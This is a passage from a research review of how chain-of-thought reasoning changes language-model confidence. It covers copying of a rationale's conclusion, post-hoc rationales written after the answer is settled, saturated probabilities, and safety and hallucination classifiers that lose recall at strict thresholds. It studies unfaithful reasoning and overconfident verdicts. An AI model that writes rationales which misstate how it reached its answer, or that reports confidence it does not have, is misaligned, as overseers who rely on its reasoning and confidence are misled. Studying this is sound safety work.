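The swap experiment shows that copying a rationale's conclusion is enough to produce a readout near 1, but it can't show that copying is the whole cause of confidence in ordinary use. A model's own rationale is about the right question and usually reaches the answer the model already favored, so a readout near 1 could come from copying the conclusion, judging it sound, or both.

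Borrowed reasoning is also unusual as an input. In training, the reasoning before an answer is nearly always about the question asked, so training does little to teach a model to ignore it. Yaldiz and colleagues assume that the conflict made the models more uncertain internally, but they did not measure this.

### When the text implies an answer without stating it

The borrowed rationales probably often stated their answer, which makes copying easy. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a harder test in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They took 50 correct answers from each of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on each of four tasks. They then had GPT-5 edit each rationale as little as possible, for instance by adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

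| Task | Answers changed by the misleading rationale |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 18–40% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 16–54% |
| Judging whether an action is socially acceptable | 10–38% |

The average over the 20 combinations of model and task is 39%, far below the 92% to 100% in the swap. This suggests that a stated conclusion has much more influence than an implied one, and that the question still influences the answer when the text doesn't settle it. However, the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, a lightly edited rationale may still support the original answer, and Cox and colleagues recorded written answers rather than probabilities.

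Copying can also produce a wrong answer when the rationale is right. *TrAC* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model correctly derives x − 2 = 8, so x = 10, but then answers 8. That answer may still have a high probability because 8 is already in the text. When the model is asked again for the final answer after the same rationale, it gives 10. The second request tests which answer the reasoning supports, but not whether the reasoning is correct.

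In conversation, a model's reply can contradict its rationale. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models' answers eight times in a row without offering new evidence. When a user asked Qwen3-32B "Are you sure?" about a question on tonsils, the model reasoned its way back to the correct option, C, but then answered D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the rationale still supported the right answer in about half of the cases where the model first switched to a wrong one.

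The probabilities at the answer position mostly matched the rationale. Among Qwen3-32B's wrong replies that followed a correct rationale, the right letter was still the most probable in 84% of cases, with an average probability of 0.82. These results support the copying explanation for the readout, but also show that the readout does not always predict the model's reply to the user.

Yaldiz and colleagues' own figures don't quite support their stronger claim that the token conveys none of the model's uncertainty. Before any further training, the three models' confidence had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 on two sets of safety labels. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports an overall AUROC of 0.633 for the certainty of answer tokens after reasoning. Some ranking ability is consistent with the copying explanation, because a hesitant or muddled rationale implies its answer less clearly and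 is probably also wrong more often.

### Removing the answer from the rationale

Welch and colleagues tested the explanation in March 2026 on models that answer questions about images. They compared four models with and without an instruction to reason first, and one of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a version trained to reason. The questions covered pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge related to a photograph (OK-VQA), expert-level exam material (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and visual mathematics (MathVista).

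They sorted the questions into four groups by whether reasoning had corrected the answer, made it wrong, left it right, or left it wrong. Answer-token probability tended to rise in all four. They also cut MathVista rationales off at successive points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer at each one. It rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

Some of this rise comes from the method. The researchers tracked the probability of the model's final answer, which has to rise on average if the reasoning influenced the choice at all. As noted earlier, a calibrated model can also become more confident in its wrong answers.

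The effect on ranking is better evidence of a fault. The main score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. It is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one. Reasoning lowered this score for answer-token probability in all 16 combinations of prompted model and question set, including those where it improved accuracy. ECE got worse in 13 of the 16.

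Agreement among ten sampled answers had a lower ECE after reasoning in all 16 cases. We would expect this if each readout mainly reflects its own rationale, because agreement compares the conclusions of several rationales.

Welch and colleagues found that confidence was higher when the rationale mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Length does not seem to explain the rise in confidence. After controlling for whether the answer was right, they found that longer rationales were associated with lower confidence, probably because harder questions lead to longer reasoning.

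That is only a correlation, so they intervened on the rationales. They took rationales by Qwen3-VL-8B that contained its answer, masked every exact mention of the answer, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the ranking scores for the probability of the whole answer.

| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
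|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full rationale | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Rationale with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Rationale with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the 3,900 OK-VQA questions, masking the answer in the rationale recovered about 94% of the lost ranking quality, while random masking recovered about 19%. The model's answers were identical with full and masked rationales, so accuracy could not have caused the difference. The no-rationale score is a less exact comparison because the model sometimes answered differently without reasoning.

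Masking recovered only about a fifth of the loss on MathVista. Mathematical reasoning can determine an answer without containing it. If a rationale includes "340 + 68 =" without the result, a model can still work out 408 and give it a high probability. Random masking also made the ranking worse, so some of the other tokens must have been useful. "Copying" in this explanation must therefore include completing an argument as well as repeating a word.

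In a smaller experiment, Welch and colleagues had the same model reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions several times in one conversation, with its earlier attempts still visible. After one round, the probability of the next answer was close to 1. They report that accuracy did not improve with it.

### The exception: asking whether the answer is correct

The same study measured a form of P(True), which reasoning did not systematically raise. Welch and colleagues showed the model its finished answer, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and normalised the probability of "yes". The question was whether the answer is correct, according to the paper's main text, but in the sample prompt it is whether the model is confident in the answer.

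The prompt contained the image, the question and the answer, but not the rationale that had produced the answer. In the reasoning condition, the model had to explain step by step why it was or wasn't confident before replying. This condition therefore measures P(True) after the model writes a new rationale that checks the answer, which makes it the most relevant measurement in the study.

The lack of a rise in the average doesn't rule out the copying explanation, because readouts can be completely saturated without their average rising, as in the earlier example of readouts split between 0.99 and 0.01. P(True) can become extreme by moving toward either 0 or 1, whereas the probability of a chosen answer can only become extreme by rising. Welch and colleagues report how often the probabilities rose and fell, but not how many ended up near 0 or 1.

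They also found that this probability had almost no relation to how many times the original rationale mentioned the answer, which is unsurprising because that rationale was no longer in the input.

Here are the ranking scores for Qwen3-VL-8B with no reasoning, with a prompt to reason, and in the version trained to reason:

| Questions | Answer-token: none | Answer-token: prompted | Answer-token: trained | P(True): none | P(True): prompted | P(True): trained |
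|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |

Prompting the model to reason worsened P(True) less than it worsened answer-token probability, and P(True) improved on the two datasets that need the most reasoning. In the model trained to reason, P(True) got worse on all four datasets. Across the four prompted models, its score rose in six of the 16 model-dataset combinations and fell in ten. The largest rise was on MathVista, from 0.491 to 0.711, and the largest fall was on pet breeds, from 0.770 to 0.319, both with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

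A written check can catch an arithmetic slip, but it probably adds little to a judgment about a dog's breed. That would explain the two extremes, though not every result in between. The comparison is also flawed because reasoning changed many of the answers the models then judged.

### Does the model decide first and argue afterwards?

A model might settle on an answer before reasoning, then write a rationale to support it. The rationale would still contain a conclusion that the model could copy when producing the verdict token, but it would provide little new evidence to justify the extra confidence.

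Cox and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary instruction-following models. A simple classifier could predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity just before the rationale, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgments. The AUROC was lower, at 0.69 to 0.88, on logical deduction, where reasoning clearly helped most of the models. When the researchers replaced the whole rationale with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations.

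Pushing a model's internal activity towards the opposite answer often changed its answer, and sometimes its reasoning too. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. But the researchers applied the push throughout the output, including the final answer, so some of its effect on the answer may have been direct rather than through the reasoning.

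The same methods worked less well on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were harder to predict in advance, except on anachronisms, and steering its internal activations had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text they generate.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for when this happens. They cut rationales off after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability of its most likely first token. For GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, this probability usually jumped at a single sentence. The largest jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's rationales, depending on the question set, and often only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's.

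Text before the jump mattered more than text after it. Altering 20% of the numbers in the text up to the jump and discarding the rest left GPT-OSS-20B's answer unchanged in 61% of runs. Altering 20% of the numbers after the jump left it unchanged in 95%. However, the second test kept the earlier reasoning intact, so the model could still rely on it, whereas the first left no passage intact.

These results do not support the idea that the model had decided before it began reasoning. Scalena and colleagues kept only rationales that made a real difference, leaving out every case where the model was right without reasoning. Before the jump, models often favoured other answers and then dropped them. The reasoning led the model to an answer, and the model kept writing long after reaching it.

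Much of that remaining text repeats or rechecks the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino et al., 2026) estimates that, in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning comes after the model has reached its final answer. If repeated mentions raise confidence, as the image experiments suggest, this text could make the readout more extreme without improving the answer. No study has tested this by adding or removing repetition before a true-or-false verdict.

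A model's answer can still change after it seems settled. Min and colleagues tested a method that stops as soon as consecutive trial answers agree. This cut Qwen3-30B's average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%.

Wrong answers can also become fixed early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured the option scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at five points in each rationale. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the other two-thirds, it took a lasting lead later, so an early decision can't be the general explanation for confident errors.

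### Does the model have doubts that the token leaves out?

The experiments above show that the verdict token follows the text. They do not establish that the model is internally uncertain in a way the token doesn't reflect, although the copying explanation is often taken to mean this. A model could follow the text without representing any doubt about it.

There is some evidence that models contain more information than the verdict expresses, such as the results from a classifier that Gulati and Wunder trained on internal activity. But the classifier learned from labelled answers, so the models may have contained signs of error that didn't lower their confidence.

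*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) shows that internal signals can affect the answer, but not that they represent uncertainty. On a logic task, removing the internal activity associated with the answer token in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. This could also have disrupted other computations in the model.

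A model's doubt can also show up as disagreement between its rationales. The 64 outputs that Yaldiz and colleagues sampled for each question could have revealed such disagreement, but they published only the share of readouts above 0.99, so it is unclear whether copying hid real uncertainty.

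## What is lost when most verdicts lie near 0 or 1?

When most verdicts lie near 0 or 1, the probabilities can become less well calibrated, rank answers less well, or leave no practical place to set a threshold between verdicts to accept and verdicts to check. Any of these problems can occur without the others, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration.

### A better ECE without better information

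Suppose a model gives every verdict a probability of 0.99, and 80% of the verdicts are right. All of them fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.99| = 0.19. If reasoning then makes the model more accurate but leaves every probability at 0.99, the scores change like this:

| Verdicts that are right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.5 |
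| 95% | 0.04 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

The ECE and the Brier score both improve, although the probabilities are equally useless for finding the wrong verdicts in every row.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows that this matters in practice by comparing small models with large ones, and the same models with reasoning on and off. The larger the difference in accuracy between two models, the larger the difference in ECE tended to be. One of the paper's corrections reweights the more accurate model's answers to match the other model's accuracy. For the 90% model in the table above, weighting right answers by 0.8/0.9 and wrong answers by 0.2/0.1 gives a weighted accuracy of 80% and returns its ECE to 0.19.

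Of the other two corrections, one compares the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and the other has both models judge the same answers. For P(True), at least one of the three corrections changed which model had the lower ECE in 70% of comparisons. That figure is somewhat high because a change under any one correction counts. Still, a study that reports only a lower ECE after reasoning may have measured little more than the gain in accuracy.

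### When different probabilities become the same number

Extreme probabilities can still rank verdicts, since 0.9999 and 0.99999 correspond to logit gaps of 9.2 and 11.5. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so two probabilities this close to 1 can round to the same value.

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 1/256 apart, so the last value before 1 is about 0.996. Software that computes P(True) in BF16 therefore turns anything above about 0.998 into exactly 1. Other formats have the same problem at larger logit gaps:

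| Number format | Largest value below 1 | Logit gap above which P(True) becomes exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.996 | 6.2 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |

Yang, Jang and colleagues found such ties in Qwen3-Reranker, a small model that sorts documents by how well they match a search query (*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, 2025). Its score comes from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token (*Qwen3 Embedding*, 2025), so it works much like P(True) without a rationale. In BF16, several documents for one query scored exactly 1, and the next group all scored 0.99609375. When the researchers ran only the last step, from logits to probabilities, in FP32, the top five scores became 0.99948, 0.99933, 0.99929, 0.99920 and 0.99914. A few ties remained because the logits themselves were still in BF16.

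The ties also distorted the evaluation, because the software had to put tied documents in some order. On one test set, a standard ranking score could vary by 38 points out of 100 depending on that order, compared with 1.2 points when the last step ran in FP32. On another score, averaging over all possible orders of the tied documents gave 68.4 for the model and 74.2 for another model, whereas the software's order had put the first model ahead, 75.0 to 74.5.

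Researchers can avoid most of this loss by recording the logit gap or the probability of the less likely verdict. Floating-point formats are much finer near 0 than near 1, so BF16 can distinguish 0.0001 from 0.00001 but not 0.9999 from 0.99999. Neither method helps if the rationale has made the order of the verdicts worse.

### Catching unsafe text with few false alarms

Chegini and colleagues at Apple measured that kind of loss in October 2025. They used language models to flag unsafe text and hallucinations, meaning answers that a source document does not support. A false alarm blocks a harmless message or throws away a good answer, so a company may tolerate very few. The researchers therefore measured how many bad items a model catches when it may flag at most 1% of the good ones.

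Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of unsafe messages a classifier catches when it wrongly flags at most 1% of safe ones. Suppose a test contains 10,000 safe messages and 1,000 unsafe ones. The researcher sets the threshold just high enough that no more than 100 safe messages score above it. If 400 unsafe messages score above it, recall is 40%.

The measure depends only on the order of the scores, but the highest-scoring safe messages affect it disproportionately. If 2% of the safe messages score above 0.999, the threshold has to be above 0.999 too, and the model misses every unsafe message that scores 0.99.

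Chegini and colleagues tested five standard models, three reasoning models and three models fine-tuned (given further training) for either safety or hallucination detection. They used nine safety test sets and six hallucination test sets, and measured the normalised probability of the label with and without reasoning. This is an answer-token probability for safety and closer to P(True) for hallucinations.

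The largest drop in recall came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned for safety. These are averages over the nine test sets:

| Fine-tuned safety model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

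At the default threshold of 0.5, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of the unsafe items but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold to remove those false alarms also removed most of the correct ones.

With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of many misclassified items. Without it, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model was less certain when it was wrong. On the HarmBench and XSTest test sets, recall at 1% was zero with reasoning, compared with 21.2% and 78.2% without. Rounding could contribute to zeros like these by creating tied scores, which a threshold must accept or reject together.

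The researchers also tracked the probability token by token during the reasoning. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, without fine-tuning, judged a harmless message from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. As the model reasoned, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% (a logit gap of −2.3) to 99% (a logit gap of 4.6).

The average probability also rose steadily across all the false alarms. Some rise was inevitable because the average includes only safe items that the model ended up flagging, but this selection does not explain why the probabilities finished so close to 1.

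Reasoning alone does not explain the drop in recall from 40.0% to 13.8%, because most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning on examples that contained reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had a recall of 31.8% when it answered without reasoning and 29.5% when it reasoned first. Fine-tuning raised the former by 8.2 points and lowered the latter by 15.7.

The other models show how much the effect varies. Each cell gives the average without reasoning, then with it:

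| Model | Safety: accuracy (%) | Safety: recall at 1% (%) | Hallucination: accuracy (%) | Hallucination: recall at 1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 21.7 → 3.5 | 58.0 → 55.4 | 3.0 → 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 31.8 → 29.5 | 67.2 → 73.1 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 33.5 → 21.7 | 75.7 → 79.1 | 46.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 32.6 → 30.4 | 78.8 → 80.3 | 46.1 → 38.0 |
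| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 24.1 | 81.7 → 83.8 | 51.0 → 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 80.4 → 80.6 | 31.7 → 8.1 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 |
| K2-Think (reasoning) | 81.7 → 82.4 | 39.8 → 16.1 | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (reasoning) | 81.9 → 80.2 | 39.9 → 22.3 | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned for safety) | 76.9 → 80.6 | 40.0 → 13.8 | | |
| Lynx 8B (fine-tuned for hallucination) | | | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 |
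| Lynx 70B (fine-tuned for hallucination) | | | 76.4 → 86.5 | 56.0 → 52.7 |

Average recall at 1% fell in all 19 comparisons, by anything from one point to 26.

### Where reasoning won

Accuracy rose in 16 of the same 19 comparisons. Reasoning can also reduce false alarms at the default threshold. Without reasoning, the standard Llama 3 8B model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items in the safety tests. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and added 63, leaving 453. A model can therefore make far fewer false alarms and still do no better at a strict threshold, if the remaining false alarms have scores near 1.

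For hallucination detection, reasoning improved the overall ranking, measured by AUROC, in seven of the ten models, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell in all ten. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a good and a bad item, while recall at 1% depends on the few good items with the highest scores. At a false-positive rate of 15%, recall was higher with reasoning in eight of the ten models.

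On some test sets, reasoning also improved recall at the strict threshold. When QwQ-32B checked answers about COVID-19 against source documents, reasoning raised its recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of the good answers at the default threshold, so the threshold hardly had to move to reach 1%. Higher accuracy did not always improve recall at 1%. On DROP, a set of questions requiring counting or arithmetic over a passage, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4%, but the model still flagged 31.2% of the good answers, and its recall at 1% fell from 7.0% to 6.4%.

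The preprint's title said that reasoning "can hurt" recall at such thresholds, and Chegini and colleagues changed this to "hurts" in the version they published in March 2026. The averages support the stronger wording, but the COVID-19 results are a clear exception.

The researchers tried telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. With the threshold set at 90%, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% on ToxicChat when reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but answering without reasoning still worked better overall. Averaging the scores from the two modes, a remedy covered later, helped more than the instruction did.

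The researchers also had QwQ-32B state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On the safety tests, reasoning raised this method's recall at 1% from 10.0% to 15.5%. Token probabilities from the same prompt had higher recall, at 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. On several test sets, stated confidence had a recall of zero. They suggest that the model used too few different numbers to allow a precise threshold.

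### Few distinct scores leave few thresholds

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight different numbers, and more than half of the time it wrote 95%.

Each distinct score allows one threshold. A user who rejected the least confident 23.6% of the labels would get 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user would have to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%. With a finer score, computed by weighting the possible digits of the stated number by their probabilities, the user could reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

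Having few distinct scores can also mislead evaluators. A common summary plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected and takes the area under the curve. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the user rejects everything. Suppose all answers have the same score and 80% are right. The user can only keep everything or reject everything, so the curve should stay at 0.8 until the end, for an area of 0.8. If the evaluator instead draws a straight line from 0.8 to 1, the area is 0.9, which gives the method credit for thresholds that do not exist.

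Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on four classification tasks. When straight lines joined the points on each curve, agreement among four sampled answers had the largest area under the curve, at 0.808. When steps joined them instead, its area fell to 0.683, the smallest of the five. The probability of the label token scored 0.723 either way, because it had so many distinct values.

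The finding about sparse scores therefore applies to stated confidence and agreement, not token probabilities. Saturated token probabilities become sparse only when they are rounded, but they can take many distinct values and still be uninformative. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode on, the label-token probabilities were still not concentrated in a few values, but their average AUROC was 0.529, barely better than chance, compared with 0.623 with reasoning off. ECE was almost the same, at 0.280 and 0.283, so measuring calibration alone would have missed the loss.

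### When the loss matters

In deferral, a system accepts the answers it is confident in and sends the rest to a person or a more expensive model. Suppose a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $20. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%, so the system should check any answer with a probability below 0.95. If every answer gets 0.99 but only 80% are right, the system checks nothing and loses an average of $4 per answer, when checking them all would have cost $1 each. With labelled examples, we could learn that only 80% are right, but not which answers to check if the probabilities also fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be right.

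Ranking among the highest scores matters more for filters, especially when their targets are rare. A filter that reads a million messages, 1,000 of them unsafe, at a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms with or without reasoning. With the recall of the fine-tuned safety model, it would catch 400 unsafe messages without reasoning and 138 with it. Reasoning might work better for someone who can tolerate many more false alarms, or who is checking answers like those in the COVID-19 set.

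Monitoring can fail even without a threshold. A company might track a model's average confidence and investigate when it drops. If nearly every verdict gets 0.99 whether or not it is right, accuracy could fall from 95% to 80% without changing the average.

None of this matters to someone who uses only the model's top answer, because they need only accuracy, which reasoning usually improves. For a judge that scores texts one at a time, however, Wang and colleagues found that the spread of probabilities helped separate texts with the same top score.

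## Why do some studies find that reasoning improves confidence?

Most studies that find an improvement use stated confidence rather than token probabilities. A model whose reasoning includes "or was it London?" may go on to write "70%", even if the probability of its answer token is close to 1. The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement between studies, but not all of it, because in some tests more reasoning made stated confidence worse too.

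### Better stated confidence on factual questions

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The study used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two testing factual knowledge and four from difficult multiple-choice exams. After reasoning, each model picked one of ten levels of confidence, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

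The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The count is a little doubtful, because the main results for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on every measure, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of the two models would make the count 27 of 30.

Higher accuracy does not explain why reasoning models gave better confidence estimates on factual questions. On NonambigQA, a set of questions chosen to have one clear answer, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57.0% against 64.0%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (72.7% against 71.8%), but its ECE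 was much lower (0.042 against 0.129). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose a confidence level of 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%.

The ordinary models also reasoned before answering, because the prompt told every model to think step by step, first about the question and then about its confidence. The study therefore compares long rationales, in which a model questions itself and changes course, with short, direct ones. To track the effect of reasoning, the researchers cut the rationales off after each tenth of their length and asked the model for its answer and confidence. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved as the rationale went on. The ordinary models' scores were best before any reasoning and worse by the end, so the direct rationales didn't improve even stated confidence.

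### What the doubts in a rationale contribute

Yoon and colleagues then edited the rationales of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version it removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another it removed the alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only what supported the final answer.

| Text before the stated confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
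|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rationale | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No rationale | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

A one-sided rationale left the ECE about as bad as no rationale. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the four versions with a rationale, so it can't explain the difference in ECE. This result is the best evidence that stated confidence improves because the model can draw on doubts it has written down. Asking the model to reason about its confidence mattered much less than having it consider other answers.

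With the hedges removed, the model gave almost all its TriviaQA answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong, so the ranking improved while the calibration got worse. The hedges seem to have affected the size of the numbers more than their order.

The edits also shortened the rationales, but length alone is unlikely to explain the result, because forcing the reasoning models to continue a finished rationale by adding "Wait," did not reliably improve calibration.

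*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) used the same method on the same R1-Distill model and found an improvement, but its baseline was no reasoning. The study fixed the number of reasoning tokens by cutting the model off at the limit and adding "Wait," if it was about to stop earlier. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The test had 270 questions, mostly on facts or mathematics.

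| Questions | Reasoning | Correct | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 on facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| 126 on facts | About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| 134 on mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| 134 on mathematics | About 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

The result on facts is striking because the reasoning barely changed the accuracy. But Podolak and Verma measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, and the model remained overconfident. With longer reasoning, 63% of its answers were right, but its confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, which implies an overall average of about 89%.

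Podolak and Verma argue that the rationale helps by bringing out other answers the model might have given. For comparison, they sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning and measured how much the answers varied in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 on the factual questions, only slightly better than stated confidence after 200 tokens of reasoning. They also found that a second model could reconstruct very similar confidences from the rationale alone.

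Their conclusion that the model has no hidden estimate of its own uncertainty and has to explore its possible answers first is too strong. In tests by Xie and colleagues, though on other models, P(True) without a rationale ranked trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. A model may well have useful information about its answer that an immediate stated confidence does not reflect.

These experiments support one part of the proposed explanation, that stated confidence can reflect doubts in the text. The evidence for the other part, that a token's probability mostly follows the conclusion, comes from the experiments that swapped or masked rationales. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Podolak and Verma measured token probabilities after the same rationales, so neither tested both parts together.

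### Hard questions that reasoning doesn't solve

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but got the opposite result on harder factual questions. On SimpleQA, where both models were right less than 8% of the time, the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.702, against 0.623 for the ordinary model. On FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises, its ECE was 0.483 against 0.438. The reasoning model's AUROC, which measures ranking, was almost the same as the ordinary model's on SimpleQA (0.611 against 0.615) and higher on FreshQA (0.769 against 0.732).

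The two models are the same as in the first study, so the questions or the prompts must explain the reversal, and the questions seem the more likely explanation. A model that rarely states a confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right 73% of the time, but not on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time.

The reasoning models also attempted questions that the ordinary ones declined. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined to answer 2,492 times and the R1-Distill model 76 times. The ECE figures include only attempted answers, so each model's figure covers a different set of questions. But the R1-Distill model still had a worse ECE on the questions that all the models of that size attempted, at 0.640 against 0.591.

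The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did not have this problem. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.324, compared with 0.515 for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy rose only from 21.4% to 29.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini each at low, medium and high reasoning effort and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. On StrategyQA, an easier set, neither changed much.

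They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE is the average confidence, so both models became surer of their mistakes. As noted earlier, this can happen even to a calibrated model, so the SimpleQA result, which also includes right answers, is better evidence of a fault.

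Mei and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. But in both the first version of the paper and the one published in 2026, calibration improved with deeper reasoning on average across the question sets. The abstract's claim fits the hard questions best. The study had no condition without reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the finding that 200 tokens of reasoning are better than none.

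The published version adds the explanation that, on hard problems, the model's token probabilities concentrate on the most likely line of reasoning. This would fit the saturation seen in other studies, but the researchers couldn't check it because they had no access to the probabilities.

Zeng and colleagues found that on two sets of science questions, models stated lower confidence when their rationales were longer, which seems to conflict with these results. Accuracy was also lower with longer rationales, and ECE stayed roughly flat up to about 10,000 tokens. The models chose how long to reason, though, and presumably reasoned longer about harder questions. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on the same questions, so their result is better evidence of what extra reasoning does.

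Together, these studies suggest that the effect depends on whether reasoning helps with the task. Reasoning can't recover a date that a model never learned, but it can make a guess look better supported. The evidence is indirect, since SimpleQA and GPQA also differ in difficulty and format. GPQA is multiple choice, while in SimpleQA the model answers in its own words.

### Improvements that are only better accuracy

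Some of the published improvements in ECE come largely from better accuracy, a problem described in the previous section. The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for three related models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The fourth column gives each model's average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident at every level.

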